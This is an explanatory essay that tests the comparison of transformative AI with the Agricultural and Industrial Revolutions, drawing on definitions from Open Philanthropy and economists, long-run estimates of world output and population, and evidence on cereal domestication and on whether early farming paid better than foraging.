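# The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as Guides to Transformative AI

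## What does it mean to compare AI with farming and steam?

The Agricultural Revolution was the shift from foraging to farming, which began independently in several regions about 12,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised production and sustained growth that began in Britain in the late 18th century, and most people associate it with the steam engine. Each changed how much people could produce and how they spent their days. The most common definition of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than either revolution.

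The definition dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in the United States, was planning to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term for the largest effects AI might have, whether or not the machines resembled human minds. He noted that two such transitions had occurred in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. The definition specifies how large AI's effects would have to be, but is not in itself a reason to expect effects of that size.

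Karnofsky added a more detailed definition because the rough one left so much to judgment. An AI system can meet it in any of three ways. It might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives the transition. It might be able to perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it might drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

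The rough version is about what happens in the world, while the detailed version, the test about jobs and wages, is about what a system can do. A system that could do most paid work would pass the detailed test as soon as its developers finished it, even if no employer had installed it and output had not changed. Karnofsky granted that neither version strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Much of the later disagreement about speed is about how long it would take for a system with these capabilities to affect the world.

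Readers also tended to picture too small a change. Open Philanthropy later explained in a note that most people took the definition for another version of the "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much more modest. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions". The Agricultural Revolution is missing from the charts because most of it happened before anyone kept records.

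Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2025 that he expected AI to bring a change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (reported in Crouse, 2025). He had just praised human adaptability, noting that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering now cope with modern civilisation, and he gave the figures as what would be different this time. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he explained that "faster" meant a decade instead of a century, multiplied the two factors to get a hundred, and said this was probably an underestimate.

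Crouse presented the 2025 remark as a claim about generative AI, which already writes text and makes pictures. But Hassabis has since applied the same figures to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the 20VC podcast, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. AGI means AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do, and at Stanford he said it was a few years away.

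Officials and economists also make the comparison, with conditions that are easy to miss. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, takes its title from the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and raises the question of whether AI could cause a second such split. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the parallel. Yet the Council confined most of its analysis to specialised AI and left out AGI. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe what may be the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution, but they had asked contributors to their 2025 conference to assume that very powerful AI exists and to reason from there. The comparison may therefore refer either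 to AI products already on sale or to machines that nobody has built.

### Why "like electricity" is a smaller claim

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to distinguish the sizes of change that people call transformative. They start from practically irreversible change, which no group could reverse, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They then define three levels by how broad the change is, meaning how many parts of life it reaches, and how extreme it is, meaning how large it is for its time.

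| Level | What changes for good | Past example | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance, autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Systems that automate decisions, practical conversation with machines |
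| Radically transformative | The same, plus a radical shift in measures of progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible | The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

The names can mislead because most other writers use "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense, which corresponds to the top level in this scheme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call that level "radically transformative."

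The middle level uses the concept of a general purpose technology from economics, meaning one that has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples, and semiconductors and computers are later ones. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, despite their effect on relations between states, because they have so few uses.

People who compare AI to electricity predict that it will spread through nearly every industry and raise productivity in most of them. Even then, the economy could keep growing at about its old pace, since a new general purpose technology may only replace the fading gains from the last one. The comparison to the Industrial Revolution is a prediction that income, health and energy use will break from their past trends. Evidence for the first claim, such as rapid adoption by firms, is therefore weak evidence for the second.

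Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below the Industrial Revolution, but they use "Industrial Revolution" for the whole transition to modern growth, including the growth that continued long after the first steam engines. Electricity supplied some of that growth, so they are ranking a part below the whole. It would be fairer to compare electricity with the steam engine, and they concede that historians disagree about how much the steam engine mattered by itself. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced a change of the top level alone, and attribute such changes to clusters of technologies interacting with society. Elsewhere in the paper, they name plant domestication and steam power as the critical technologies that, at least initially, drove the two revolutions. Both statements can be true if one technology starts a process that many others continue,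 but that historical claim needs its own evidence.

They suggest the problem may be less severe for AI. AI is arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. If so, the term "AI" is closer in breadth to "mechanisation" than to "the steam engine".

### The technology, the growth and the way of life

"Farming" can mean a domesticated plant, a long period in which the world economy grew at a new pace, or life in a settled village. "Steam" can likewise mean an engine, an era of growth, or work in a factory town. A person can build or copy an engine, and a historian can often date it. An era of growth is a pattern in output figures, and many inventions and institutions contribute to it. Output figures are a poor measure of how people live.

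None of these guarantees the others. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers deal with each other without starting an era of growth. The AI-driven surveillance in Karnofsky's definition could transform political life without adding to output. Spending on a technology can also raise output before the technology makes anyone more productive. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI-related investment added 1.3% to US output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, and notes that this comes before any productivity gains.

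Hassabis drew part of the distinction himself at Stanford. He called the technology AGI and used "the singularity", a term from science fiction, for the era he expects to follow it. How fast the change seems depends on which of the two is timed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, which fits the century Hassabis has in mind. Industrial living standards took much longer to spread around the world, and a comparison that used that longer period would have to time AI in the same way.

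### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

Output is everything an economy produces in a year, valued at constant prices; for the whole world, economists call it gross world product. The level of output is its size in a given year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at its current growth rate. For a growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is

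ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years (0.693 divided by 0.0296). At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 divided by 0.262). A tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude, takes 78 years at 3% and just under nine at 30%. A century of 3% growth multiplies output about 19 times. A century of 30% growth would multiply it about 250 billion times, so growth at that rate could hardly continue for generations.

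A one-off rise in the level of output is much smaller than a lasting rise in its growth rate, but the two are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages. The Council of Economic Advisers lists published estimates of AI's effect on output in a table, with a note flagging this difference. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of 7% after ten years, or about 0.7% of extra growth a year. The highest estimate of this type is a gain of 45% over the same period, or nearly 4% of extra growth a year. The economist Robin Hanson's estimate, in the last row, is also 45%, but it is an annual growth rate for an economy in which machines can do every human task. Growth at that rate would multiply output 41 times in a decade.

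For comparison, the Council cites a 2010 estimate that information technology had raised US output by about 14%. Most of the AI forecasts on the list are no larger. Although the document begins with the Industrial Revolution, these forecasts describe something like a general purpose technology.

Hassabis's claim can be read in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that output tripled over the industrial century, from 1 to 3. Ten times that increase in a tenth of the time would take output from 1 to 21 in a decade, or about 36% growth a year. In the second reading, which is more natural for an economist, the change is proportional, so ten times the change means ten triplings. Output would then triple every year and end the decade 59,000 times larger. His factor of a hundred applies to the output added per year in the first reading and to the rate of growth in the second. He has not said which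 he means, or whether "impact" refers to output at all, so his figures are more useful as an expression of scale than as a testable forecast.

Some economists have proposed a threshold that statisticians could in principle observe. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) put economic growth first among nine "grand challenges" for their field. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they call AI transformative if it increases growth in total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. If the historical average were 1% a year, the threshold would be roughly 3 to 5%, and productivity would double every 14 to 23 years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is still far below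 either reading of Hassabis's claim.

### More people or richer people

Higher output can support more people or make the same number richer. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, it supports more people. Suppose a new crop allows a valley to feed 1,500 people at the standard of living that 1,000 had before. For a time the original 1,000 eat well, more of their children survive, and the population grows. As it nears 1,500, the surplus per person disappears, leaving people about as poor as their ancestors. Economists generally think farming societies worked roughly this way until the Industrial Revolution, when output began to outgrow population for good. A chart of income per person may therefore show little change at the Agricultural Revolution, though a chart of total output shows a great deal. If output grew at 30% a year, population would fall far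 behind, since human populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year. Output per person would have to rise, whoever received the gain.

The comparison raises two questions that may be linked. One is how quickly AI could change the growth of output, given how quickly farming and steam did. The other is whether people could undo the change if they came to regret it. Open Philanthropy's note suggests that the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been nearly certain by 1810, before most of that effect had occurred. If AI followed the same course, the chance to turn back could pass before anyone saw anything unusual in the growth figures.

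## How large were the two changes on a logarithmic scale?

On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, world output is almost flat for 12,000 years and then rises steeply. This shape doesn't by itself show that the growth rate changed, because anything that grows by a constant percentage for long enough looks much the same. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, the same height, so a rise from 1 to 10 takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage appears as a straight line on this axis, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed.

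Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Output equals population times income per person, so output's growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of the growth in population and the growth in income per person, measured the same way.

### World output since 10,000 BC

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Toby Newberry found only two attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth using something close to the best available methods. Only one of them, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* by the economist J. Bradford De Long (1998), goes back further than AD 1. De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person.

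The figures below are De Long's up to 1900. The 2020 income figure is his figure for 1800 multiplied by 13.7, because *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) reports a rise of 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. The last row is approximate because the two series use different prices. Income is in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for differences in the cost of living between countries.

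| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Output (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | $1.4 |
| AD 1 | 170 | $404 | $69 |
| 1700 | 610 | $607 | $370 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,050 |
| 2020 | 7,800 | about $9,900 | about $77,000 |

The next table gives the same changes in orders of magnitude. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Period | Population | Income per person | Output | Output, per century | Average doubling time of output |
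|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.63 | 0.07 | 1.70 | 0.017 | 1,770 years |
| AD 1 to 1700 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.043 | 700 years |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 123 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 years |
| 1900 to 2020 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 23 years |

On a logarithmic scale, population growth accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in output up to 1700. Since 1800, higher income per person has accounted for slightly more than half.

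Between 10,000 BC and 1800, population rose from roughly 4 million to 1 billion, a factor of 250, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, in nearly 12,000 years. Since 1800, population has grown about 8-fold and income per person perhaps 15-fold, so output has grown by a factor of 120, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, in little over 200 years. Growth therefore averaged about 0.02 orders of magnitude per century before 1800 and about 0.9 after it, some 45 times faster. The 15-fold rise in income is slightly more than the Groningen figure of 13.7, but it covers a longer period, and using 13.7 would lower the total by only 0.04 orders of magnitude.

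This comparison slightly understates growth in the farming era, because it counts only population before 1800 but both population and income afterwards. On De Long's figures, income roughly doubled between 10,000 BC and 1800, which brings the earlier total to about 2.7. Output would then have grown proportionally more during the farming era than it has since, though industrial growth is continuing. Each total also includes the effects of everything else people invented in the period, from writing to vaccines.

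### How researchers made the ancient figures

The world's population in 10,000 BC can only be estimated. Most researchers rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones estimated the populations of separate parts of the world. Newberry calls the general approach educated guesswork. For the period before 10,000 BC, McEvedy and Jones reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations, and they joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky".

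Later population series agree with McEvedy and Jones's atlas partly because they copy it. De Long used figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who took most of them from the atlas. HYDE 3.2, a widely used database of past population and land use, is nearly identical to the atlas until the mid-20th century. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on estimates from decades earlier. De Long noticed how close the published series were and warned that this did not make them correct.

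De Long then inferred income per person for the centuries before 1820 from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, world income per person and the population growth rate had risen together, with about $1,165 more income per person for each extra percentage point of annual population growth. He assumed that this relationship was Malthusian and had also held in earlier times.

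De Long's income figures before 1820 are largely derived from the population figures. In Kremer's series, population grew from 50 million in 1000 BC to 68 million in 800 BC, or about 0.15% a year. Multiplying that percentage by $1,165 gives roughly $180. Income in De Long's series is about $340 when population hardly grows, so the estimate for 800 BC should be near $520, and his published figure is $530. Between AD 200 and 400, population stays at 190 million and income falls back to between $350 and $362.

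When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 on the website of Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He also offered a check that does not depend on population figures. Skeletons suggest that men in farming societies before industrialisation averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches for the foragers before them and for men today. Heights did not consistently rise or fall between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age.

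This is good evidence that most farmers were poor and stayed poor. It fits less well with the start of the income series, which rises from $344 in 10,000 BC to $406 in 4000 BC, while people were becoming shorter. Faster population growth counts as a sign of higher income in this series, so the series cannot show a change that left people more numerous and worse fed.

Angus Maddison, the British economist behind the other main series, compiled figures by country and region. He explained in *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003) that the evidence from before 1820 is most comprehensive for population, and that growth in those centuries was largely "extensive", meaning it came from having more people. He often had to assume a figure for income. A review in the journal Connections, *A. Maddison: Contours of the World Economy 1–2030 AD*, objects that he assigned any sufficiently primitive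 society a subsistence income of $400 without explaining the number. Of his 27 estimates for AD 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450.

The assumption affects estimates of growth in later centuries. In *The World Economy*, published by the OECD Development Centre, Maddison estimates that average world income rose by about 50% between 1000 and 1820, while population rose fourfold. If people in AD 1000 had higher incomes than he assumed, the rise was much smaller.

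Comparing prices over such long periods is also difficult. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, in a passage that De Long (2016) reprinted in *Must-read: Emanuele Felice*, complains that Maddison-style estimates assume that differences in the cost of living stayed the same for centuries or even millennia. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), who maintain the current version of Maddison's database, analyse the biases that come from using 1990 prices, 2011 prices or several sets at once in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. Our World in Data's popular chart, *Global GDP over the long run*, shows one continuous line from AD 1, but it combines Maddison's own growth rates before 1820, the Maddison Project's growth rates from 1820 to 1990, and World Bank data from 1990 onwards.

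### If income hardly changed before 1700

If income per person stayed near subsistence until about 1700, then output until that date was population multiplied by a constant, and the two lines have the same shape on a logarithmic chart. Robin Hanson (2000) relied on this when he argued that reasonable population estimates provide reasonable output estimates up to about 1500. Under this assumption, the output series adds no evidence about the Agricultural Revolution beyond the population series. Newberry sees two turning points in population, at the start of farming and at industrialisation, but only one in income. He rejects the Maddison-style series because most of its result comes from its assumptions. De Long's alternative lets income vary, but only slightly, because it uses a Malthusian rule.

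In *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, an ancient historian disputes the claim that income per person did not grow before 1800. But Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, cites an estimate that average incomes before industrialisation were between one and three times subsistence, even at the height of the Roman Empire. A tripling is about 0.5 orders of magnitude. Population grew by 2.2 orders of magnitude between 10,000 BC and 1700, so it would account for most of the growth in total output even if income per person had tripled.

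### Which conclusions survive the uncertainty

A U.S. Census Bureau table lists the main published population estimates side by side. HYDE's compilers also give their own margins of error, based partly on the literature and partly on judgment.

| Year | Published estimates (millions) | Spread in orders of magnitude | HYDE's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 95% |
| AD 1 | 170 to 400 | 0.37 | 75% |
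| 1700 | 600 to 679 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 1800 | 813 to 1,125 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 1900 | 1,550 to 1,762 | 0.06 | 5% |

The published estimates are closer together for 1700 than for 1800, although the evidence for 1700 is worse. Because the series borrow from one another, HYDE's margins are probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the spread between the estimates.

The difference in pace remains even with the published figures that most favour the farming era, which are 1 million people in 10,000 BC and 1,125 million in 1800. If income per person also tripled over that period, output grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 0.03 per century. With the same population figure for 1800, output has since grown by 2.0 orders of magnitude, or 0.9 per century, which is 30 times faster.

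It is much less clear which era had the larger total change. Estimates of population growth alone before 1800 range from 1.9 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The total since then depends on how one values goods that nobody could buy in 1800. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on such goods, and in his preferred series he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying by four adds 0.6 orders of magnitude and could bring the industrial total to 2.7.

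De Long defended the adjustment by saying how unhappy he would be if he kept his income but could buy only what existed before 1800. Newberry replies that someone who had grown up in 1800 would not miss what came later. He prefers the series without the multiplier, which the tables above use. Both have a point, but De Long is measuring the range of what people can buy, while Newberry is measuring how much better off they feel for it.

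The timing of the first acceleration is also uncertain. In De Long's series, output grew by only 0.14 orders of magnitude in the five thousand years after 10,000 BC and by 1.56 in the next five thousand, so a chart of the series bends upwards thousands of years after farming began. But published population estimates for 5000 BC range from 5 to 20 million, and De Long mentions one estimate about eight times higher than the others. If that one is right, most of the population growth before AD 1 had already happened by 5000 BC. Archaeologists can also use radiocarbon dates to estimate early growth rates independently of these figures.

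The ranges also don't show whether growth was already speeding up before 1700. Population may have grown by 0.012 to 0.026 orders of magnitude per century before AD 1, and by 0.010 to 0.035 between then and 1700. These ranges overlap, which a curve fitted to a single series leaves out.

### The Industrial Revolution beside the Black Death and the world wars

Muehlhauser compiled the six measures that Open Philanthropy later charted: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people living above extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. He included war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly people and goods.

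All six measures turn sharply upwards soon after 1800. Average life expectancy probably stayed within a range of about five years before industrialisation, and it has since peaked about 36 years above its earlier high. For war-making capacity, Muehlhauser used scores by the historian Ian Morris, in which every army before 1600 scores less than a thousandth of what the West scores in 2000.

The flat lines before 1800 are weaker evidence than the rise afterward. Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines for life expectancy and poverty to represent what historians generally believe. His democracy data begin in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. The income figures are De Long's, and the scores for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no usable long-run measure of happiness or social ties, and gave up trying to estimate how many people were enslaved.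 For convenience, he adopted the common view that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of all these changes, though he thought it "quite plausibly wrong".

He then estimated what share of the world's population the worst catastrophes killed. The Black Death of 1345 to 1353 killed about 9.7%, Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5%, the influenza pandemic that followed the First World War 3.3%, the Second World War 2.9%, and the First World War 0.8%. His figure for the Black Death is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a low estimate of 21 million deaths and a high one of 68 million. A 9.7% loss is a fall of 0.04 orders of magnitude, whereas population has risen by 0.94 orders of magnitude since 1800 and output by 2.1. None of these disasters appears to have changed the long-run course of any of his measures.

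### What disappears on a logarithmic chart

In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser reports that the jump after 1800 is still visible on a logarithmic scale, so it is not just an artifact of a linear scale. Some charts, including De Long's, also use a logarithmic scale for time. On De Long's chart, the last hundred years take up twice as much width as the nine hundred before them, and the slope of the line no longer gives the growth rate.

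A logarithmic chart also gives no sense of absolute amounts. The doubling of output since 2000 added nearly $40 trillion a year, but on the chart it is as tall as a doubling in 10,000 BC that added $1.4 billion. World averages hide regional differences. According to the OECD's summary of Maddison's figures, income in Western Europe was more than twice that of the rest of the world by 1820. By 1913, Western Europe and its offshoots had more than six times the income of the rest.

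Long declines in population are easy to miss on a logarithmic chart. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimated world population at 256 million in AD 200, 206 million in AD 400 and 254 million in AD 1000, which means no net growth in eight centuries. On a logarithmic chart of population since 10,000 BC that is 20 centimetres tall, the fall of a fifth between AD 200 and 400 is about six millimetres. The 14th-century fall, which he put at 443 million in 1340 to 374 million in 1400, is less than five millimetres. Muehlhauser says the Black Death doesn't show up on his population chart partly because the annual data are interpolated between sparse estimates. He expects that complete data would show the dips but leave the trend unchanged, because populations typically recovered within a few decades. Biraben's figures suggest a slower recovery from the Black Death, since population in 1400, half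 a century later, was still 16% below its 1340 level.

De Long's income series contains another such decline, a fall of a third between 1000 and 1300. Muehlhauser supposes that it felt awful to live through. But De Long inferred the fall from slow population growth in Kremer's figures, whereas Biraben estimates that population rose from 301 to 400 million in the 12th century alone. De Long's rule would put income around 1200 at about $670 per person if applied to Biraben's figures, compared with $386 in De Long's series.

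## What did domesticating plants do to output?

De Long's series shows very little growth in output for five thousand years after 10,000 BC, although people in several regions took up farming during that time. One likely reason is that wild plants turned into crops slowly. Another is that an hour of early farming probably produced less food than an hour of foraging. Farming raised output mainly by letting more people live on the same land, and the population grew slowly.

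### How harvesting changed the plants

Ripe ears of wild wheat and barley shatter, dropping their seeds on the ground. Mutations in two genes, BTR1 and BTR2, keep the ear in one piece. A wild plant with such a mutation leaves few descendants because its seeds stay on the stalk instead of spreading.

Farming turned this handicap into an advantage. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) lists the practices that researchers think favoured intact ears: late harvesting, sowing each year from household stores and, later on, regular use of sickles. By the time of a late harvest, many shattering plants have lost their seed, so the grain that people carry home comes disproportionately from non-shattering plants. When people sow that grain the next year, non-shattering plants make up a larger share of the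 crop, and their share rises again with each harvest, even if nobody intends or notices it.

In *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, the Catalan version of their 1990 study, Hillman and Davies define domestication as the selection of rare mutants that lack features needed to survive in the wild. They applied simple farming methods to wild-type einkorn and emmer (two early wheats) and barley, measured how strongly each method favoured the mutants, and put the results into a mathematical model. In their model, the crops could become fully domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps within only 20 to 30, if people used particular harvesting methods when the ears were partly or nearly ripe. In some cases, people would also have had to move to new plots, where the soil held no seed from earlier shattering (seed-scattering) plants.

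A simple calculation shows how much the pace depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that one plant in a million holds its seeds at first, and that each such plant contributes *w* times as much seed to the next sowing as a shattering plant. Wheat and barley mostly pollinate themselves, so the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants grows by a factor of about *w* each year. To reach 99% of the crop, the ratio has to rise about 100 million-fold, which takes

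18.4 / ln *w* years.

If *w* is 2, this takes 27 years. If *w* is 1.1, it takes 193 years, and if *w* is 1.01, about 1,850 years.

### Why it took thousands of years

Archaeologists can often tell shattering wheat from non-shattering wheat because an ear that shatters by itself leaves a smooth scar, while one that has to be threshed leaves a rough scar. Tanno and Willcox (2006) found in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* that non-shattering wheat emerged about 9,500 years ago and that shattering wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, they examined 804 pieces of wheat ears from four villages in Turkey and Syria. The oldest village had no domesticated wheat, and the domesticated share was higher at each younger village.

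Whitlam and colleagues report a similar delay in southern Jordan. At the village of el-Hemmeh, barley and emmer still had wild ears between about 9400 and 8700 BC. When people lived there again, from about 7500 to 7000 BC, both crops had mostly domesticated ears. Across the Fertile Crescent, non-shattering ears became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC. If people began cultivating wild cereals between 9700 and 8700 BC, the change took between 1,200 and 3,400 years.

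Purugganan and Fuller used archaeological remains to estimate how strongly farming favoured the new traits. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* reports that they found weak selection, comparable to natural selection. This corresponds to a *w* close to 1.01 in the calculation above.

Hillman and Davies calculated how fast domestication could happen if farmers used the right methods, so their result is consistent with this record. Early cultivators may often have used other methods. Some evidence from el-Hemmeh suggests that people gathered barley while it was still green. Green ears hold their seeds whether wild or mutant, so an early harvest gives the mutants no advantage. Farmers who replaced a failed crop with seed from wild stands would have undone some of the progress. Small early plots may also have contained no mutants. Whitlam and colleagues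 add that the weeds found with early cereals don't fit regular tillage, so the first cultivation may have been quite different from later farming.

Some researchers doubt that the plant remains can support such a slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* urges archaeologists to reconsider how they interpret counts of shattering and non-shattering ears, and treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication. Genetic studies also once seemed to favour a rapid origin. But *Using archaeogenomic and computational approaches to unravel the history of local adaptation* explains that those studies could not clearly distinguish the two timetables, and that later models showed the genetic data to be compatible with a slow one. The slow timetable now has more support, though its length depends on what counts as the start.

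Judging by grain size, domestication also didn't suddenly increase the harvest. At el-Hemmeh the average barley grain measured 2.40 by 1.64 millimetres when the ears were still wild, and 2.47 by 1.77 millimetres after domestication. Whitlam and colleagues used carbon isotopes to estimate how much water each grain had received, and found that larger grains tended to have received more. Water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size, and barley from the nearby village of Sharara had smaller grains despite growing in wetter conditions. Still, people could have improved their harvests by choosing damp ground long before the plants depended on them.

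### Output per field and output per hour

Farming produced more food per hectare than foraging, but Bowles (2011) concluded in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* that it did not produce more per hour of work. Many scholars have assumed that farming saved labor, as later inventions such as the steam engine did, and that foragers took it up for this reason. Nobody recorded how long the first farmers worked, so Bowles relied mostly on evidence from recent foragers and from recent farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land.

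A fair comparison has to include work outside the field. Husking and grinding can take half of a farmer's total working time or more. Bowles also assumed that 10% of the harvest is lost in storage and that farmers keep 5% of the rest for seed, so they have to grow 1.17 kilograms for each kilogram they process. The energy they get for an hour of work is then

*k* × *f* × *c* / (*p* + *s*).

Here *k* is the harvest in kilograms per hour of field work, *f* is the edible share, and *c* is the kilocalories per edible kilogram. In the denominator, *p* is the time needed to process that harvest and *s* is the field time including losses, or 1.17 hours.

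In the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1944, farmers with hoes harvested 1.58 kilograms of maize per hour, containing about 4,560 edible kilocalories. Grinding that maize with stone tools would take 2.73 hours. With 1.17 hours in the field, the total is 3.90 hours, or nearly 1,170 kilocalories an hour. Bowles raised all his farming figures by 7.9%, because the first farmers probably had more land to choose from, which brought this one to 1,260. Without the grinding time, it would have been above 3,900, higher than any of his figures for foraging.

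On average, cultivation yielded 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging 1,662. Bowles then allowed for two further disadvantages of farming. Farmers work for months before they eat, and they depend on a few crops that may fail together. Because a bad year hurts farmers more than a good year helps them, an uncertain harvest is worth less than a certain one of the same average size.

To quantify the risk, he combined data on land and surviving children for 206 women farmers in Kenya with a series of maize yields in Colorado from AD 600 to 1300, estimated from rainfall. He assumed that farmers relied on two crops and foragers on nine species, and that each crop or species varied independently. Under these assumptions, risk reduced the value of farming by 8% and of foraging by 2%.

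| What Bowles compared | Cultivation (kcal per hour) | Foraging (kcal per hour) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food per hour, without risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| A foraging family deciding whether to farm a little | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| A group living by farming, judged by its surviving children | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

For the family in the second row, he used only the foragers' risk, because a small garden hardly narrows the diet, but assumed a discount rate of 20% a year to reflect impatience. For the farming group, he used the full farming risk and a discount rate of only 2% a year, because waiting affects the number of descendants much less than it affects how people feel.

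### How reliable the comparison is

Bowles had 15 estimates for crops and only five for wild foods. The highest foraging figure, 2,629, is a reconstruction, based partly on experiments, for the prehistoric Great Basin in the western United States. Another comes from a single antelope drive in 1917. Without the reconstruction, the foraging average falls to 1,420 and the ratio rises to 0.73. With only the three living groups in the sample, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Hiwi of Venezuela, the ratio is 0.77. The Ache and Hadza figures fall within the range for crops of 764 to 1,260. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain, although farming has the lower average in each case.

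Most of the likely biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops that people have improved for thousands of years. In a stand of wild einkorn, 46% of the harvested weight was edible, compared with 76% for modern einkorn. Bowles thinks the edible share of the first crops may have been about two-thirds of the figures he used, which would by itself reduce the farming average to roughly 700 kilocalories an hour. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the rich coasts and river valleys. The main bias against farming is that some recent farmers have less land than the first farmers had. Bowles corrected for this using data from 19 farms in The Gambia, where extra land made little measurable difference.

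He also compared foraging and farming the same plant, and found a much smaller difference. Wild einkorn yielded an estimated 1,074 kilocalories an hour for foragers and 1,147 for farmers, but farming fell 2% to 9% behind once he accounted for risk and delay. The larger gap in the main comparison may therefore come less from planting than from diet, since foragers can choose the wild foods that yield the most for their effort, while cereal farmers have to process grain.

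### Why farming spread anyway

A family can gain from a little farming even if an average hour of foraging yields more, because it will first give up the foraging that yields least, and an hour in a garden may well yield more than that. Bowles accepts that this could explain why many foragers farmed on a small scale. Full-time farming is harder to explain, because the family must also give up its best wild foods, while each new field is farther away or has worse soil.

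His explanation shifts from families to groups. In a few places with unusual soils, weather or shortages of wild food, farming may have been the better way to live. Groups there could then have outgrown their neighbours. Settled life made children easier to raise, partly because parents no longer had to move them from camp to camp. Stored grain and livestock attracted raiders, so farmers had reason to invest in weapons. Farmers' greater numbers also helped them take land from foragers. Farming could spread this way even if farmers worked harder and, as many skeletons suggest, had poorer health.

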